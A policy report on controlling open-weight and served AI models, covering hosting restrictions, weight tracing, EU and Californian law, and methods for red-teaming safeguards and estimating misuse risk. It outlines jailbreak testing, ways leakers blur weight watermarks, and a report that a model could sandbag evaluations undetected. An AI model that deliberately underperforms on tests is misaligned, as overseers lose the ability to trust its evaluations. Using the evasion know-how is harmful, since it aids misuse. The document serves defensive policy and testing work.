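Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, above all Hugging Face. These sites can delete a file or hide it from searches. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive forum, but copies stayed available elsewhere. Determined users can also turn to file-sharing networks or a site in another country, such as Alibaba's model-sharing site in China.

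Hosting sites could start by restricting the thousands of models labeled as having no safeguards. But safety researchers need such models. Anthropic, for instance, used a model without refusal training to write the examples for its classifiers. Sites could keep these files available to identified researchers instead of deleting them.

Cloud companies can restrict some use of the strongest open-weight models because these models are too large for most people's computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven specialized chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users would rather rent those chips than buy them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors control by the firms that provide access to models rather than export rules.

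A cloud company that runs an open model as a service has nearly the same controls as a company that serves its own model. If it only rents out the machines, it knows who is paying but can't easily see which model is running. It could inspect what its customers run, but some would have good reason to object, such as a hospital that processes patient records on rented machines.

This control also weakens as small models improve. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 gigabytes, so it can run on an ordinary laptop without involving a cloud company.

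### Banning Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, the debate in Washington turned to the businesses that use and host Chinese open-weight models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying sanctions were "on the table", and there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations backed a letter opposing broad restrictions.

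A ban could punish companies accused of distillation, but as Amodei pointed out, it would do little to prevent misuse. It would also have hurt Hugging Face, which relied on a Chinese model during the July attack. Making companies liable for the models they host would do somewhat more to prevent misuse, since criminals without their own hardware would have to rent it abroad.

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, regardless of origin. This addresses the danger better than a ban based on nationality, because someone designing a virus would gain just as much from an equally capable American model. But a foreign developer could still publish a model that failed the tests. The testing authority could then tell American sites and cloud companies not to host it, which would make the model less convenient to use, but people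 could still get it elsewhere.

### Licenses and gated downloads

Developers usually publish weights under a license, and some licenses forbid certain uses. Meta's license prohibited military use of its Llama models, but researchers linked to the Chinese army reportedly adapted one for a military chatbot. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. Meta could not withdraw the model, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to order the army to delete it. Licenses are much more effective at restricting companies that have assets and a reputation to protect.

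With a gated download, the developer checks people before they get the file. On Hugging Face, a developer can require users to log in, share their contact details and wait for approval. The developer can also ask for their institution and research purpose, much as managed access programs do for biological tools. Gating keeps out anonymous users and gives the developer a list of everyone who received a copy.

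In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied. Someone posted them publicly about a week later. Limiting access to approved applicants is therefore most useful when the group is small and its members would face consequences for a leak, or when a delay of a few weeks would help. For a capability that must stay restricted for years, a protected environment like the one Carter and Butchello suggest is a better choice.

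### Tracing copies

To be able to trace a leak, a developer can give each recipient a slightly different file. For example, it could choose ten small changes to the weights that barely affect the model's answers, and apply a different combination of them to each copy. This allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, distinguishable copies. If a copy appears online, the developer checks which changes it contains and looks up who received it.

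A careful leaker can blur the marks by fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights. Two recipients can also average their copies, which mixes their marks together. The developer can respond by using thousands of marks instead of ten, so that enough survive to identify a leaker. But a match doesn't prove that a laboratory leaked the model, because someone may have stolen its copy.

A hosting site may also need tracing to tell whether a newly uploaded model is a modified version of one it has removed. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the site can compare the two models' weights number by number. The weights of a model and its fine-tuned version usually remain very similar, while those of unrelated models with the same design show almost no resemblance. To avoid detection, an uploader can rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, so the site has to check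 for that too. The comparison can't detect a new model distilled from the removed one, because the new model has different weights.

Tracing is thus mostly a deterrent for people whom the developer or the police can reach. It doesn't get any copies back.

### European and Californian duties

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. From August 2026, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

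Open-weight models with a suitably free license are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but they lose the exemption if they pose systemic risk. Developers of the strongest open models therefore have the same safety duties as developers of served ones. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, that would in practice mean taking down the original file.

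A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that, since nobody can monitor an open-weight model after release, the code encourages its developer to concentrate on safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to users. Developers that sign the code agree to make their safeguards robust to jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account their release plans. The code suggests, for example, giving access only to vetted users at first and holding back the weights.

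The code's security commitment lasts until the developer publishes or deletes the weights. It doesn't apply to models less capable than one anyone can already download. As with other relative thresholds, this exemption covers more models each time a more capable open model is released.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

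The Californian law has no exemption for open-weight models, but it doesn't forbid publishing them. It mainly requires companies to state their rules and follow them, so a developer with lax rules can comply more easily than one with strict rules. The fine is small for companies of this size. Still, the law lets outsiders check companies against their stated rules, whereas they can't check companies against the federal framework because it is unpublished.

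### The risks of central control

The features that make a served model safer also concentrate a great deal of power. After a single letter on a Friday evening, every user of Fable 5 lost access for nearly three weeks, though almost none had done anything wrong. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it.

Foreign users were in the weakest position. When Mythos 5 became available again, US organizations got it first, and Anthropic still had to negotiate with the government over access for its international partners. Conner says it is unclear whether the federal framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A country that defends its power grid with a model served by an American company could lose access during an unrelated dispute. Just Security adds that many governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to depend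 entirely on expensive proprietary systems.

Governments can also use emergency powers as ordinary leverage over companies. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Officials could threaten export controls to demand changes that have little to do with hacking, and a company worried about its next release might agree without telling anyone. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly lets one political party use the newest models before an election and denies them to the other.

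Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were now deciding "who's in and who's out", with no law or oversight. Much the same complaint applies when company executives decide, but a customer rejected by one company can try a competitor, whereas the government can restrict all the American companies at once.

Open weights protect people from restrictions by governments and hosting companies, but they protect attackers equally well. For the most dangerous capabilities, the harm from protecting attackers probably outweighs the benefit. The better remedy is to limit the power of governments and hosting companies by requiring published criteria, appeals to someone independent, and orders that expire unless officials renew them.

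Orders can also be much narrower than the one in June. Officials were worried about hacking, but they restricted users by nationality. This blocked foreigners from harmless tasks such as translating a poem, and it would have let American criminals keep using the model if Anthropic had been able to tell users' nationalities apart. Anthropic could already send blocked cyber requests to a weaker model. Officials could have ordered it to do the same with every request to find software flaws until it had fixed the jailbreak. That would have addressed the reported danger and let nearly everyone keep working as usual.

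## Testing whether a restriction holds

The US government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique. To find out whether a restriction holds, testers have to attack the whole system as a real adversary would, including by trying to gain access to an account or the weights.

### Planning the test

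A test plan needs to specify an adversary and their budget, since safeguards that stop a casual attacker may barely slow an intelligence agency. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The biological threats in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) range from a novice working with a known pathogen to an expert trying to create a new one.

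Testers then choose tasks that match what the adversary is trying to do. For biology, these might be questions about every stage of making a weapon. For hacking, they should include complete multi-step attacks, because a model that refuses a blunt request may still carry out the attack one step at a time.

A fixed list of hostile prompts tests a restriction less well than an attacker who reads each answer and tries again. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, while attacks that adapted to the model's answers accounted for most of the remaining successes. Testers should also send legitimate requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of hostile prompts.

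Testers need at least the access an adversary would have. For a public model, they would use an ordinary account and try to open new ones after a ban. For a restricted tier, someone should play a dishonest employee of an approved customer. For an open-weight model, testers need the weights and enough data and computing power to retrain them. AISI recommends such full-access audits because testing only a model's inputs and outputs can't show what a modified version would do.

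Developers sometimes give testers much more access than an attacker would have. OpenAI let AISI see the reasoning of the models that monitor biology requests, and switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately. This extra access partly makes up for having only a few testers to represent thousands of attackers, but it also makes it harder to estimate, from the hours the testers spent, how long an attacker would need.

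Everyone should agree on what counts as a failure before the test starts. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken the model, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can discover it. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. A developer could use the scale to set a pass mark by promising, for example, not to launch a model with an unrepaired jailbreak above level 2. Like other relative thresholds, the scale becomes more lenient as existing tools improve, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to them automatically gets a 0.

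The plan should also specify how much testing to do. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be 1% per attempt, because a run of 300 failures would then happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). With a 1% success rate, 10,000 attempts by real attackers would produce about 100 successes.

A passing result also goes out of date. The developer has to repeat the test when it changes the model, its tools or its filters, and when attackers learn new methods. In February 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so systems that had passed before then needed to be tested again.

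### How long experts need to break a served model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one in every system they had tested, but the time it took varied enormously. The table adds a newer result from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6.

| System | Subject | Time AISI's experts needed |
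|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| Leading model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours, using a new technique |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Hacking | Often a matter of hours, with a success in every round of testing |

The roughly fortyfold increase between the two biology tests is progress, but it doesn't extend to every subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biology but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones with more testing.

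Other testers measure how many dollars it takes to break a model's restrictions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four served models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

AISI's success against GPT-5.6 seems to contradict this, but AISI had information that FAR.AI probably lacked. It could read the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, and see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. OpenAI had also tried to block AISI's jailbreaks before the launch. Even so, FAR.AI's result wouldn't reassure a developer worried about the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe, who could spend twice $14,000.

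Time to break is most useful for comparing systems that the same team has tested in the same way. It also shows that safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, and it attributed most of the difference to the effort companies put into their defenses.

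The time AISI's experts need to find a jailbreak is a poor measure of how long real attackers would be delayed. A novice would probably need far longer to discover one, but only minutes to copy one from a forum. The time also doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct or whether a novice could use them. And someone prepared to spend six months on a weapon is unlikely to give up because of a seven-hour delay, unless the company notices the attempts and closes the account.

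### What it costs to restore an open model

How long a model takes to jailbreak matters much less if it is open-weight, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than company-served ones.

The better measure is the cost of restoration, meaning the least someone must spend to bring the restricted capability back above the danger threshold. This includes computing, data, expert time and failed attempts. Testers can try budgets of, for example, $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and record how capable the model becomes at each. They should use several methods and keep the most dangerous result, as TamperBench does. If an attack succeeds, restoration costs no more than the testers spent, but a failed attack shows only that their method didn't work at that budget.

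The developer then has to compare this cost with the cost of getting the capability elsewhere. Suppose restoring a filtered model's virology knowledge costs $50,000. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already free to download, publishing the filtered one adds little risk. But if the cheapest alternative costs $500,000, publication saves an attacker $450,000, which could be a reason not to publish.

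A served model with weak safeguards can be one of the cheap alternatives. An attacker who could get equivalent help by jailbreaking it for under $300 would rarely pay $50,000, except perhaps for privacy. But a developer shouldn't count on a competitor's safeguards staying weak, because the competitor can repair them next month, while the published weights will still be available.

A single dollar figure for the cost of restoring a capability can also obscure who could restore it. If restoration needs unpublished laboratory data, a rich amateur may fail even though a government laboratory could do it cheaply.

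### From testers' hours to expected harm

A developer can't determine from hours or dollars whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To address that question, the developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, and in a control case, that safeguards keep people from using an ability the model has.

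Clymer and colleagues wrote an example control case for a hypothetical company that serves an AI assistant. The company gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how many the testers get answered as they spend more hours evading the safeguards. It scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards).

Constant bans would interrupt this test, so the testers keep their accounts. The company tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. Another team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate how much faster illegal methods would be.

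The result is a curve for each tester, and its shape matters as much as the first success. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find adds seven hours to an attacker's project, no matter how many questions the attacker then asks. If each of 50 questions needed its own seven-hour jailbreak, the safeguards would add 350 hours.

Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. These estimates go into a simple formula:

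expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The safeguards affect the last term by using up the attacker's time. If an attacker has a 2% chance of success after ten weeks with an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another ten weeks, the attacker needs 20 weeks to reach 2%. In the following invented example, 100 people a year make an attempt, and half give up after ten weeks and the other half after 20.

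| Assistant available | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| Without safeguards | 2% | 6% | 4.0 |
| With safeguards that double the time needed | 0.4% | 2% | 1.2 |

The unguarded assistant adds 3.7 successes a year (4.0 − 0.3) and the guarded one adds 0.9, so the safeguards prevent about three quarters of the added harm. The company can multiply the added successes by the harm per success and compare the result with a limit it set beforehand. For a pandemic weapon, 0.9 extra successes a year would be intolerable.

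The case also depends on what the company does after launch. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company keeps testing, and if the estimated risk is heading above the limit, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month. They simulated a sudden collapse of all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to finish their projects, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for attacks that someone can finish in a day, which surely include some cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

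The weakest part of the calculation is its inputs. Nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, and an estimate ten times too low makes the expected harm ten times too low. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A company can choose pessimistic values throughout, but multiplying several of them together may make a fairly harmless model look alarming. Writing these guesses down is still better than leaving them unstated, because outsiders can then dispute them.

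Some of the assumptions are already out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues judged that models could not reliably fake good behavior in safety tests. In 2026, OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it could do so without being detected. A company using this kind of safety case now needs separate evidence that its model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

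The example doesn't cover open-weight models, and a developer couldn't keep its commitment to correct problems within a month once the weights were published. A developer publishing weights would normally need an inability case that still holds after an attacker has fine-tuned the model.

### The same odds for both forms of release

An example shows why the ability to repair a restriction matters. Suppose 200 people try to break a restriction each year, each with an independent 1% chance of success, so about two succeed. If a company serves the model, it detects and repairs each break after an average of 30 days. If the model is open-weight, the first person to succeed posts a copy with the capability restored, and that copy stays available.

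Over five years, the restriction on the served model is broken about ten times. Each break lasts a month, so the capability is exposed for about ten months if none overlap. The restriction on the open-weight model is first broken after about six months on average, which leaves the capability exposed for the remaining 54 months. The table also shows what happens if each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed.

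| Chance of success per attempt | Served model: months exposed in five years | Open-weight model: months exposed in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 22 |

Even with safeguards ten times harder to break than the served model's, the open-weight model is exposed for an average of 22 months, more than twice as long as the served model. There is about a 37% chance that nobody breaks the stronger safeguards in five years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but if someone does, the developer can't undo it.

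For the served model, faster repair is as valuable as stronger safeguards. Cutting the repair time from 30 days to three reduces the exposure from ten months to one, even if the chance of success stays at 1%. But a company that never notices a break loses most of its advantage.

The comparison changes if the capability soon becomes available elsewhere. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind proprietary ones. If an equally capable, unrestricted model appears after six months, only exposure before then adds to the risk. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, that exposure is about one month for the served model and 2.2 months for the open-weight one.

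These figures measure how long the capability is available, not how much harm people do with it. They probably understate the difference between a jailbreak and a restored model, because one person may keep a jailbreak secret and use it while monitored, whereas thousands may download a restored model and run it unobserved.

### What outsiders can check

People outside the company can rarely run all these tests, but they can see some failures. A jailbreak that still works weeks after publication shows that repairs are slow. Low prices for jailbreaks on criminal markets are another bad sign. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy any jailbreak a novice could afford. For an open-weight model, outsiders can test whether modified copies from hosting sites perform dangerous tasks about as well as an unrestricted model.

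A developer's test report can also reveal weaknesses in the test. The refusal rates OpenAI reported for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came from prompts that attacking models had written to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, was bound to do badly on them, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the gap between the two rates exaggerates the improvement. Astra's score is more credible because half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training.

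A defense that blocks every known attack may still fail against new ones. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best one only lowered Sol's score on a hacking test from 83.6% to 83.0%. It succeeded 10% of the time against the early safeguards and never after OpenAI improved them, but AISI found other jailbreaks in every round. Like the capability profiles that failed on held-out questions, a defense can do well mainly because its designers have already seen the test.

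Outsiders should also notice when a developer leaves out a test that it reported for an earlier model. OpenAI reports that four private teams found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which is encouraging. But its report on Astra's jailbreak testing includes no result from AISI, whose findings were the most worrying part of the GPT-5.6 report. There may be an innocent reason, such as unfinished testing, but the four teams' result can't substitute for AISI's.

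Independent testers can supply context that a developer's comparison lacks. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. That trade looks less reasonable when Astra is compared with the best models, which refuse over 90% according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

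Outside testing isn't always fully independent, however. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Nothing suggests that they changed the findings, but readers wouldn't know if a company had refused to approve a report. Because companies can withhold unfavorable results, the ones they do publish, such as AISI's on GPT-5.6, deserve extra weight.

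Developers have good reason to withhold some evidence, since a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers. For this reason, OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards only summarizes a longer internal report. But secrecy also makes it easy to leave out an embarrassing number. A better contract would give the company a fixed period to fix the problems testers found, then let the testers publish their conclusions without its approval, leaving out details an attacker could use.
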